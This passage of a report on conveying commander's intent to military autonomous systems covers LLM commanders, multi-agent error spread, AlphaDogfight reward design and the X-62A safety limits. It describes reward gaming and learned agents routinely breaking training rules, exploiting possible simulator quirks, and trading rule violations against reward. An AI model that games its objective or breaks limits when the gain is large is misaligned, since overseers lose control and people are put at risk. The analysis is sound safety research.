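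When a vehicle could not complete its task, usually because of poor navigation, others had to take over the task or the commander had to rethink the plan. Northrop Grumman's ground vehicles could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. Nobody could command a vehicle that had lost contact with the team's tasking software. At an earlier exercise, the company Heron Systems replaced the team's bidding system with decentralised auctions, so that vehicles out of contact could pick up tasks through their neighbours. This would be useful under jamming, but it still relays tasks rather than the purpose behind them.

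OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can task more than a hundred vehicles. It is weaker evidence about conveying intent, because people did not give the vehicles the mission's purpose and instead issued new tactics as they learned more. The mock enemy was also fairly simple. Printed tags that cameras could easily read represented hostile forces, bombs and other objects, and the organisers classed only 26 of 1,901 tags as dynamic.

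### A language model in command

Another option is to put a software commander between the human and the vehicles. In the U.S. Army's RoboLeader experiments, which Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) review in *Humans and Autonomy*, a software agent supervised several simulated vehicles and suggested new routes when something unexpected happened. Short explanations helped operators avoid misusing the agent's advice, but superfluous information worsened their performance.

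Wang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, gave the software much more authority. They simulated battles between two teams of five ground vehicles in an arena measuring 30 by 16 metres. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looked at the arena from above and described the vehicles, their surroundings and the state of each region. A smaller language model read this description and sent each vehicle an action type, such as "attack" or "lure," and a waypoint. Conventional software then drove the vehicle there. (Some air-combat systems similarly have one trained policy choose among simpler ones.)

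Wang and colleagues trained the models on the decisions of an expert system with 11 hand-written rules. They compared the result with other ways of commanding the same vehicles, using ten experiments for each pairing.

| Commander | Wins against rule-based enemy | Wins against enemy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 58% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 56% |
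| One vision-language model, with expert training | 67% | 71% |
| Two models, without expert training | 67% | 71% |
| Two models, with expert training | 83% | 80% |

The full system did best against both enemies, and it needed both the division of labour and the expert training to do so. But ten experiments is a small number, and if each were a single battle, the gap between 67 and 83 percent would be fewer than two wins. Decisions took about 15 seconds on average, long enough for a vehicle at top speed to drive the length of the arena.

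In one battle, the language model split two vehicles to surround a pair of enemies instead of sending both through the same exit. Wang and colleagues think this went beyond what the expert system could do. But each vehicle received only its own action and waypoint. A vehicle ordered to lure an enemy isn't told why the ambush matters, so it can't choose a better spot if the enemy goes the other way and the link fails. The orders also depend on the vision model, which sometimes got vehicles' positions wrong when they clustered together. In one case this directly affected the orders for two of them.

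The study did not test nested intent, because the purpose was always to eliminate the other team. A harder test would change the purpose halfway through, for example from destroying the enemy to delaying it, and measure how quickly the orders changed.

### Errors between agents

If language models command other language models, a mistake may grow or shrink at each level. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured this by running teams of agents on the same question with and without an injected error. They estimated how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these responses along the route that messages took through the team. In the simplest case, a chain with one type of error, the responses multiply:

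$$\text{error out} = m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3 \times \text{error in}$$

If three agents in a row each pass on 80 percent of an error, about half of it remains, and if each enlarges it by 10 percent, it grows by a third. Across six team layouts, including hierarchical ones, the predictions of Yu and colleagues had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that did not account for team structure. When they gave retrieved evidence to the agent their method picked out, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without retrieval. The agents were answering knowledge questions, so the figures may not apply to drones, but the approach could help an armed force decide which part of its software to fix first.

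Agreement among a team's agents may also be weak evidence that a claim is true. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that small errors can become a false consensus as agents reuse each other's messages. A single false claim eventually reached all the agents when one hub connected them, 92 percent in a layered chain, and 98 percent in a mesh, where it spread more slowly. An orchestrator that mistakes one ford for another could therefore receive three matching reports that all depend on its own mistake. Software that tracked where each claim came from prevented errors from ultimately spreading in at least 89 percent of runs. According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a lead model accepts false information far more often when its sub-agents are weaker models, as small models on drones probably would be.

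Language models also leave things out when they delegate. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that some models failed to call on a specialist even when their instructions required it, omitted information the specialist needed, or delegated work too early, as when one asked another agent to change a file on a code branch that did not exist yet. These were office tasks, but a drone told to "watch the ford" without the deadline or the reason would also lack information it needed.

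### Conflicts between tasks and shared limits

Tasks that serve the same purpose can still interfere with each other. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that as the OFFSET swarms grew, DARPA restricted the launch area and the time for deployment so that teams would have to deal with the resulting logistics problems. The Raytheon team reduced the risk of collisions by dividing its opening surveillance tasks by region and giving each region its own start signal. This works well while a planner can see every task at once, but a drone that changes its own task may fly through another drone's region.

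Drones may also all make the same sensible change. Suppose jamming cuts off all three drones at the bridge, and each notices that nobody is watching the ford. If they all go there, the chance of warning under the original odds is 0.281, compared with 0.655 if they all stay. Ranking them in advance would prevent this. Drone 3 would move first, drone 2 would follow only if the ford became the likelier route, and drone 1 would stay. This needs no messages after launch, although the drones could still act on different estimates if only one of them had seen the column.

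Subtasks also have to inherit the constraints on the task above them, but software can't always copy a constraint to every subtask. Each drone can have its own copy of the rule to stay out of the neighbouring unit's airspace. But if the platoon may transmit for only six minutes in total, copying that limit to three drones allows 18 minutes, so the planner has to divide the six minutes among them. A rule that at least one drone must stay on the road is harder still, because no drone can check it without knowing where the others are.

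Some limits become apparent only on the ground. Northrop Grumman's virtual map at Fort Campbell lacked the site's trees, so the operator drew no-go zones around them by hand. A drone that later planned its own route would need those zones as well as the original map. It would also need data on how strict each limit is. Miller's duty to avoid something "if possible" and report if not suits a preference about routes but is too weak for rules of engagement.

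### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that carries the battalion's full intent can adapt better, but it is also more useful to an enemy who captures it. In the convoy example, the enemy would learn which bridge to attack and that trucks will be on it before 06:00. *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms* (Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues, 2019) points out that giving every robot a complete copy of the mission makes a swarm more robust but also helps an attacker work out the swarm's goals.

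Their alternative uses hashes, short codes that are easy to calculate from data but hard to reverse. The operator combines the correct observation and action for each step, hashes each combination, and stores the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. In one experiment, robots had to collect coloured tasks in a secret order. A robot that found a red one would hash "red" together with "carry to target" and compare the result with the stored hash for the next step. If they matched, the robot made the delivery; otherwise, it kept searching. Both simulated and physical robots completed their missions without an explicit description of the overall objective.

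With this method, a robot can recognise the next step when it comes across it but cannot work out a new one if the plan fails, which is a serious drawback for commander's intent. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020) extends the idea by encoding every permitted way to complete a mission. This allows more flexibility, but someone must still list the ways. Secrecy is also weak when there are few possibilities. In another of Castelló Ferrer and colleagues' experiments, robots formed a maze on a grid of 25 cells by stopping in the right ones. A captor who knew the scheme could probably hash all 25 combinations and recover the plan.

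A simpler compromise for the drones at the bridge is to load them with the platoon's purpose and the odds for each route, but leave out the convoy and its timetable. That is enough for them to find the 0.792 allocation. A captured drone would reveal that someone cares about the crossing, which the enemy could guess from seeing drones overhead. Because the drones don't know about the convoy, they might keep watching the bridge after the convoy no longer needs it, but this usually does little harm when the aircraft are unarmed.

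## Reward functions as statements of intent: the AlphaDogfight Trials

Planning software can take a purpose and a set of odds as input shortly before a drone takes off, but a trained policy usually cannot, so engineers have to turn the purpose into a score before training starts. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated fighter jets in 2019 and 2020, are an unusually well documented example of this because one team published its reward formulas.

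In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation and picks an action, and the simulator returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The agent has to keep trying unfamiliar actions because one of them may be better than anything it has done so far. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average total reward. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

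The reward function is in effect the agent's order. A company commander who receives an unclear order can ask the battalion about it, or work out what it probably means from the battalion's purpose, but the training software has only the formula. If two ways of winning a fight score equally, training does not favour the one the engineers had in mind.

### Eight teams and one pilot

DARPA wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to build the simulator, write practice opponents and run the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The eight teams were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged from major defence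 contractors to a firm of four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to fly. By the final in August 2020, most could perform a range of basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves that pilots learn for close combat. Heron, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent, Falco, then won 5–0 against an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counts 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot.

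The contest was much simpler than real air combat. Each fight was one F-16 against another, with guns only. The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor error. Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, which spared him the forces of real turns but also deprived him of the physical feel of the aircraft. One condition favoured him, since, as Aviation Week's *DARPA* points out, the pilot could learn during the event and the agents could not.

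### A score that is almost always zero

An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of the direction of its nose. The agent did not have to pull a trigger. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

$$D(d)=\frac{3000-d}{2500}\quad\text{for } 500\le d\le 3000,\qquad D(d)=0\ \text{otherwise.}$$

A second of accurate aim counted for 1.0 at the minimum range of 500 feet, 0.6 at 1,500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet, near the maximum range. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

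An untrained agent would almost never score, and engineers call such a reward sparse. A cone that extends one degree to each side covers about one thirteen-thousandth of all possible directions, so a randomly pointed nose would hardly ever be on target even with the opponent in range. Discounting made the problem worse, because Lockheed Martin's agent chose actions 50 times per second with γ = 0.99, so a hit ten seconds in the future counted for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent, of a hit now.

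The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward function to guide learning toward the real goal. An engineer who knows that pilots win by getting behind an opponent can reward the agent for getting there, long before it lands a shot. But DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping tends to reward unintended behaviour, and that it can keep an agent from finding better solutions because the developer has specified part of the answer.

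Suppose an agent receives 1 point for every step it spends behind its opponent, until the fight ends. Destroying the opponent ends the fight, so if this were the only reward, the best policy would be to follow the other aircraft for five minutes and never shoot.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. The engineer picks a function Φ that assigns a value to every situation, and the agent receives γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′. Over a whole fight, these terms cancel out except for an amount that depends on the starting position, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Lockheed Martin's terms mostly reward an agent for being in a good position rather than for moving into one, so they lack this guarantee.

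### The terms in Lockheed Martin's order

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN. It came second in the tournament and, like Falco, beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. It contains three low-level policies that fly the aircraft and a selector that decides which of them is in control. Each has a reward function made from some of these terms:

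| Term | Effect on the score | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Falls as the nose turns away from the opponent | Two shooter policies, selector |
| Relative position | Rises behind the opponent, falls in front of it | Control-zone policy |
| Closure | Rises when gaining on the opponent from behind | Control-zone policy |
| Shots given | Rises while the opponent is in the gun's cone | All |
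| Shots received | Falls while the agent is in the opponent's cone | All |
| Minimum altitude | Falls as the aircraft nears the 1,000-foot floor | All |
| Too close | Falls when a pursuer is about to overshoot | Control-zone policy |

A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays of the trained policies, and the engineers revised the formulas until the behaviour looked right. These reviews served some of the purpose of a backbrief, but they could happen only after training, which took up to a month for each policy.

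Two of the printed formulas contain errors. The "too close" term penalises distances above 800 feet instead of below, and a doubled minus sign turns the penalty for being shot into a reward. The software was presumably correct, since an agent trained to seek out enemy fire would be unlikely to have come second. If the software had contained the sign error, the training algorithm would have optimised for getting shot, whereas a human pilot would question such an order.

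### One angle and the head-on attack

The control-zone policy tries to reach a position behind the opponent from which the opponent cannot shake it off. Two angles determine its relative-position term. Let θ be the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and φ the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, each divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1. A φ of 0 means the agent is directly behind, and a φ of 1 means it is directly in front. The term is

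$$r_{\text{position}}=(\theta-2)\,S(\varphi)-\theta+1$$

where *S* is a smooth switch that goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as φ passes one half.

In both shooter policies, Lockheed Martin replaced this term with a pointing term, −θ^(4/9), which does not depend on φ. The table gives rounded values of both terms in three situations.

| Situation | Relative position (control zone) | Pointing (shooters) |
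|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, nose on target | +1 | 0, the maximum |
| Head-on, nose on target | −1 | 0, the maximum |
| Opponent directly behind, nose pointing away | −1 | −1 |

The control-zone policy's reward scores meeting an opponent head-on as badly as having one on its tail, while the shooters' reward scores it as highly as a perfect chase. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters consequently learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Nobody instructed them to do so. Their reward also lacked the closure term, so before the shooting started it did not favor an approach from behind over one from the front.

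A head-on attack also puts the agent in the opponent's line of fire, and both shooters lose points for that. The aggressive shooter earns more points for close hits, while the conservative shooter earns about the same at any range within the rewarded zone. If both aircraft aim equally well, the conservative shooter's gains and losses in a head-on exchange roughly cancel; otherwise, the one that aims better comes out ahead.

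### Choosing between three policies

The selector picks one of the three policies ten times per second. Its reward includes terms for pointing and altitude, but the shot terms dominate because Lockheed Martin wanted the selector to stay close to the contest's scoring. The result resembles nested intent, because a low-level policy can train solely to get behind an opponent, while the selector uses that skill only when it helps to land shots.

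The engineers tested successive versions in 100 fights against each of three of Lockheed Martin's own agents. The table totals the results for the versions relevant to the selector's reward.

| Version | Selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b (entered) | Shots, pointing, altitude | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | Shots only | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
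| 11a | Shots, pointing, altitude | 179 | 60 | 61 | 119 |
| 11b | Shots, pointing, altitude | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

The version rewarded only for shots lost about as often as the others, but it turned many wins into draws. This fits the theory that sparse rewards make it harder to learn to get into position. The altitude term probably mattered less. Version 10 hit the altitude floor three times in 300 fights, and so did version 11b, which had the altitude term. The low-level policies had already learned to stay high enough.

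The comparison is not a clean experiment, though. Version 10's control-zone policy trained for four weeks and version 9b's for three. Versions 11a and 11b trained from a different mix of starting positions. Version 9a differed from 9b only in having one day less training, yet it scored 116, 18 points lower. If the fights were independent, the difference between two versions' scores would have a standard error of about 19 points from chance alone, so the 43-point gap between versions 9b and 10 is suggestive and the smaller gaps are less so. Lockheed Martin entered version 9b because of its result in this test, so its score of 134 probably slightly overstates how good it was.

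### How PHANG-MAN gave away near victories

In the final, PHANG-MAN landed 7 percent more shots than Falco but did less damage per shot because it fired from farther away. Falco often destroyed it in the first head-on exchange but was left with little health. Pope and colleagues noticed that PHANG-MAN seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking.

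They suspect a training shortcut. Fights between the shooters had ended too quickly to provide much shooting practice, so the engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. Breaking off to get a better position makes sense in a long fight, but the real contest often ended before another pass. PHANG-MAN also received no information about its opponent's health, so it could not detect when one more second of fire would win.

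The published formulas suggest another possible cause. The selector's reward for a hit falls from about +5 at 1,500 feet to about +0.09 at 800 feet, while the penalty for receiving a hit at 800 feet is meant to be the full −5. Under the contest's damage rule, both aircraft would do 0.88 units of damage per second at that distance. If the software matched the printed range factors, the agent was following its order when it broke off near 800 feet. The engineers may have wanted to prevent overshooting, but their formula gave almost no reward for the most damaging shots.

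### Heron's league

Heron used a simpler reward. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, said it was based on the angle and distance to the target, with some other terms built on them. Heron put more of its effort into the opponents, training Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Self-taught agents often learn to beat one style of opponent and fail against another, and a league guards against this.

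The agents developed the head-on attack in this league. Darcey thinks they became so good at ordinary manoeuvres that they could no longer get a steady shot at each other, and fights ended in draws. The agents that then rose to the top opened with a shot as the two aircraft rushed together. "We never told it to shoot on the merge like that," Darcey said.

The damage rule rewarded the tactic. Two aircraft closing at a combined 1,250 feet per second, or about 850 miles per hour, would cross the zone between 3,000 and 500 feet in two seconds. The average damage rate there is 0.5 per second, so an agent with perfect aim would do 1.0 unit of damage in a single pass without outmanoeuvring its opponent. The opponent could do the same, so the fight depended on who held the nose steadier. Heron had trained Falco to fly smoothly and to adjust the controls about ten times per second, while many competitors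 seemed to do so 50 times. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that this won many of the exchanges with Lockheed Martin, because Falco kept its opponent in the cone for fractions of a second when the opponent had lost Falco from its own.

When an opponent avoided the head-on pass, Falco could still turn with it and get behind it. In the fifth fight, Banger dived towards the altitude floor, where earlier versions of Falco had often crashed when on the defensive. Heron had since trained Falco out of this weakness, and Falco won the fight.

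### What the score left out

In real air-to-air training, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) required most aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. Pilots also had to stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail once they were within 9,000 feet. Since 180 degrees is head-on, the second rule prohibited Falco's favourite approach, the head-on gun attack. The simulator enforced neither limit. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits on separation and gun angle.

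According to the Center for Public Integrity, Falco sometimes veered away less than 100 feet from a collision. The gun did no damage at ranges under 500 feet, so an agent gained nothing by passing that close, but the match rules that Pope and colleagues set out include no penalty for a collision or a near miss.

On one reading, the stated objective was flawed. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the separation rule is useful in combat as well as in training, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine. The scoring also treated a win with almost no health left as equal to a win with no damage. An air force would value them differently, since the surviving aircraft has to fly home and perhaps fight again. Falco's record of 213 kills and 16 losses against other agents is excellent for a contest, but a commander might want to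 know after how many of those kills its aircraft could have landed safely.

The opposite reading is that Falco found a legitimate tactic that human habit had excluded. The Air Force's limits were rules for peacetime training and would not bind a pilot in a war. Banger said that following them builds habits that leave a pilot uncomfortable with a head-on gunshot, which the agent would exploit. The Navy squadron commander who wrote for The War Zone makes the same point, and adds that the shot is hard for a person anyway, because the pilot has about three seconds to work out range, direction and lead while trying to avoid a collision. On this reading, the human applied a rule in a situation it was not written for. Banger wanted a machine to use the tactic against a lone enemy in combat: "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot."

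The two readings disagree mainly about what the aircraft is worth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that head-on attacks destroy the enemy 90 percent of the time and cost the attacker's aircraft 20 percent of the time, while careful pursuit has rates of 70 and 5 percent. Let *c* be the cost of losing the attacker, measured in enemy aircraft destroyed. Head-on attacks are better when

$$0.90-0.20\,c \;>\; 0.70-0.05\,c$$

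which means when *c* is below about 1.33. A cheap drone may well meet this condition, and an F-16 with a pilot on board almost certainly does not. The same manoeuvre can therefore serve one commander's intent and violate another's, and the contest's score had no entry for the difference. Pope and colleagues suggest that PHANG-MAN, with its greater caution, could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most. The trait that cost it the final might be worth having in service.

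Beyond winning dogfights, DARPA wanted to earn pilots' trust so that a human could eventually supervise several aircraft while software handled the close fighting. Falco's victory helped, but its training did not reward anything a human partner would need. Darcey said that Falco could not accept input from a person. A commander who decided on the morning of a fight to value the aircraft more highly therefore could not have instructed Falco to do the same. Darcey also said that Falco would respond badly in a two-against-two fight if it expected a human wingman to make the same head-on passes.

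### Putting limits into a reward

Rules of engagement are constraints that no gain can justify breaking. If an engineer added the 500-foot rule as another penalty, the agent might still break it when the expected reward exceeded the penalty. Under PHANG-MAN's altitude term, for example, the selector loses about 4 points per step for flying too low at 1,100 feet, but it can gain about 5 for an accurate shot. The shot is still worth taking on points, and only the risk of losing the whole fight at 1,000 feet weighs against it.

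Designers sometimes set a very high penalty for breaking a rule. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that destroys two opponents and then leaves the permitted area should still finish with a negative score. Such penalties make violations rarer without forbidding them, and can teach an agent to stay far from the boundary even when the mission requires going near it.

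Shaping is still common, and so is the gap that produced Lockheed Martin's head-on shooters. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) explains that rewarding only the final result often leads to poor exploration and unstable training, and it adds terms for tactical advantage and missile threats. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), which also trains teams of aircraft, gives the advantage term in full:

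$$r_{\text{adv}}=\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\,e^{-d/D_{\max}}$$

Here θ is the angle in radians between the agent's direction of flight and the direction to its nearest enemy, *d* is the distance to that enemy, and *D*ₘₐₓ is the maximum engagement range. At half that range with the enemy directly ahead, the agent gets a reward of about 0.61 whether it is chasing the enemy or approaching it head-on. A separate penalty for incoming missiles discourages some head-on approaches, but only once the enemy has fired. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), by contrast, simulated F-16s get extra reward for staying behind the opponent.

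Better tools can help engineers notice such gaps. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for air-combat training, records each reward term separately, so a developer can see which term an agent is collecting when it behaves oddly. It records only the terms that developers included, so it cannot identify a missing one.

### An advantage that might exist only in the simulator

Javorsek also raised the possibility that the agent had found a quirk of the software. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that it might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" and noted "some peculiar behaviors in the engagement." On the day of the final, he also said that pilots never trust simulation alone (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*).

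The head-on attack is a plausible candidate. It relied on exact knowledge of the opponent's position, which real sensors do not provide. A small error in position would matter a great deal for an agent that wins by holding its aim within one degree. The attack also relied on a gun that did damage the instant the nose lined up with the target. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target.

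Lockheed Martin found that even rounding errors could change a result. When it ran the same network on a different model of graphics processor, the outputs differed by around one part in a million. Repeated 50 times per second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but the same fix can't remove the errors of a real radar.

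Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, nonetheless treated it as beyond debate that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The trials support the narrower claim that agents could learn within a year to out-aim an expert pilot when both had near-perfect information. The simulation could not test whether the head-on attack would still work with real sensors and real bullets, against a pilot who had practised against it.

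## From simulated dogfights to real aircraft: the Air Combat Evolution programme

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials as part of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), whose next step was to let learned agents fly a real jet with people on board. A simulated F-16 can pass within 100 feet of its opponent, or tear its own wings off, without hurting anyone, so the engineers then had to add rules that the simulations had left out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, these included rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure.

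The jet was the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight controls can make it handle like other aircraft, and an agent can send commands to them much as it would to a simulator.

### The flights of 2022 and 2023

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 test flights with agents in control between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents belonged to a separate AFRL project and fought a simulated enemy at long range. ACE's agents, which fought simulated dogfights, came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, the maker of Falco, in 2021. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results," which it does not describe.

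Testing continued until September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes engineers reprogramming the agents almost daily. Because the agents changed so often, the flights tested the method of building them more than any particular agent.

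In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks, and finished with head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in a little over a second.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, as saying there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign. Those rules include the limits on separation and gun angle that both sides had broken in the simulator.

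That is an achievement, but 21 flights is a small sample. If each flight had an independent 10 percent chance of a violation, all 21 would still be clean about 11 percent of the time. The software also kept changing, so the clean record does not come from a single agent.

Officials withheld the results for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, so nobody outside the programme knows who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that asking who won misses the nuance of the testing. He has a point, since the flights were mainly about safety. But an agent can keep every rule by fighting timidly, and without the results outsiders can't tell how much the rules reduced performance. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the agents still attempted Falco's head-on gun attack.

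### What a penalty can and cannot prevent

Engineers can build a safety rule into such a system by penalising violations in the reward function, by enforcing a hard limit in separate software, or by testing many agents and flying only those that follow the rule. The choice affects what the aircraft does when breaking the rule would give it an advantage.

Suppose an agent gains 100 points for a win and loses 40 for coming within 500 feet of its opponent. During a chase, it can either break off or continue inside that limit.

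| Situation | Chance of winning if it breaks off | Chance if it presses on | Gain from pressing on | With a 40-point penalty | With a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chase | 50% | 80% | 30 points | Breaks off | Breaks off |
| Opponent about to escape | 10% | 90% | 80 points | Presses on | Breaks off |

Training would therefore teach the agent to respect the rule in ordinary chases and to break it when the prize is large.

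A penalty of more than 100 points would fix this example, because no win is worth that much. But pilots and agents usually break such rules by taking risks, not by deciding to. Let *q* be the probability that a manoeuvre leads to a violation, *P* the penalty and Δ*G* the gain. The manoeuvre pays when

$$\Delta G > q \times P$$

With *q* at 5 percent and a penalty of 150, any gain above 7.5 points is worth the risk. To deter a manoeuvre that gains 80 points, the penalty would have to exceed 1,600, which could make the agent too cautious to dogfight.

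A hard limit blocks the forbidden action, whatever the gain from taking it. The X-62A already had a system of this kind. The Air Current describes "safety trips," proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the jet and hands it to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the limits confine experiments to part of what the aircraft can do, which leaves room for a recovery. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight had been no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

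Testing is the remaining method. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says that before the company's agents could fly, they had to win more than 90 percent of fights they started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those they started on the defensive. The criteria for stopping a fight included descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

Selecting agents by their test records can easily make those that pass look safer than they are. If 50 agents each break a rule in 1 percent of fights, and each is tested in 100 fights, about 37 percent of them, or some 18 agents, will finish without a violation despite being no safer than the rest.

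### Which method kept the X-62A within the rules?

ACE combined training, separate limits and testing. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA says it developed methods to train and test agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance, training rules and clear lines of fire. Johns Hopkins APL says it implemented training rules and safety protocols while building the software that connected the agents to the aircraft, and that it monitored those rules in the software. It is not public whether this software blocked forbidden manoeuvres or only flagged them.

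The reward functions and the number of times the automatic trips fired are not public either. This matters because "no violations" could describe an agent that has learned to stay clear of the limits or one that keeps heading for them until a trip stops it. The safety pilots never used their switch, but that doesn't show which kind of agent was flying, because the trips work without it. Shield AI writes that it aimed for "near-zero" safety violations, which suggests that at least one developer did not expect training alone to eliminate them.

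The two agents would behave very differently in service. An agent that has learned to keep its distance can keep fighting, while a safety trip ends the fight and hands control to a human, who would not be on board an uncrewed aircraft.

### A limit that lets the aircraft keep flying

One alternative is to correct a dangerous command without disconnecting whoever gave it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a system on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre. It finds the smallest margin *h* that the aircraft would have from any limit along the way, and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command accordingly:

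$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}\ \text{ for } h \ge 0$$

The constant β sets how early the software steps in. If β were 0.5 and the margin were measured in seconds, the backup manoeuvre would have under 1 percent of the control at 10 seconds, 37 percent at 2 seconds and all of it at zero. The formula does not include how much the pilot would gain by crossing the limit.

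A human pilot flew the tests and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, the aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and out of the forbidden airspace, though it bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. It exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g because the software limited the command and the real controls overshot it slightly. How strictly the software can enforce a limit therefore depends on how accurately it models the aircraft.

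These flights did not test Guardrails on a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but in a simulation of the X-62A. After some tuning, the filter prevented collisions and kept the aircraft within its boundaries.

Another advantage of separate limits is that a commander can change them without retraining the agent. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested safety rules meant to keep an agent within limits the user sets. An air force could use a 500-foot minimum in training and a smaller one in war.

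### Keeping a rule without knowing its reason

Guardrails capped the load at 4 g largely to protect the pilot. In an uncrewed aircraft, only the strength of the airframe matters. A filter given the limit without the reason for it would still enforce 4 g, even if a harder turn would save the aircraft. Someone who knows the reason, such as an engineer, would have to notice that the limit should change and raise it.

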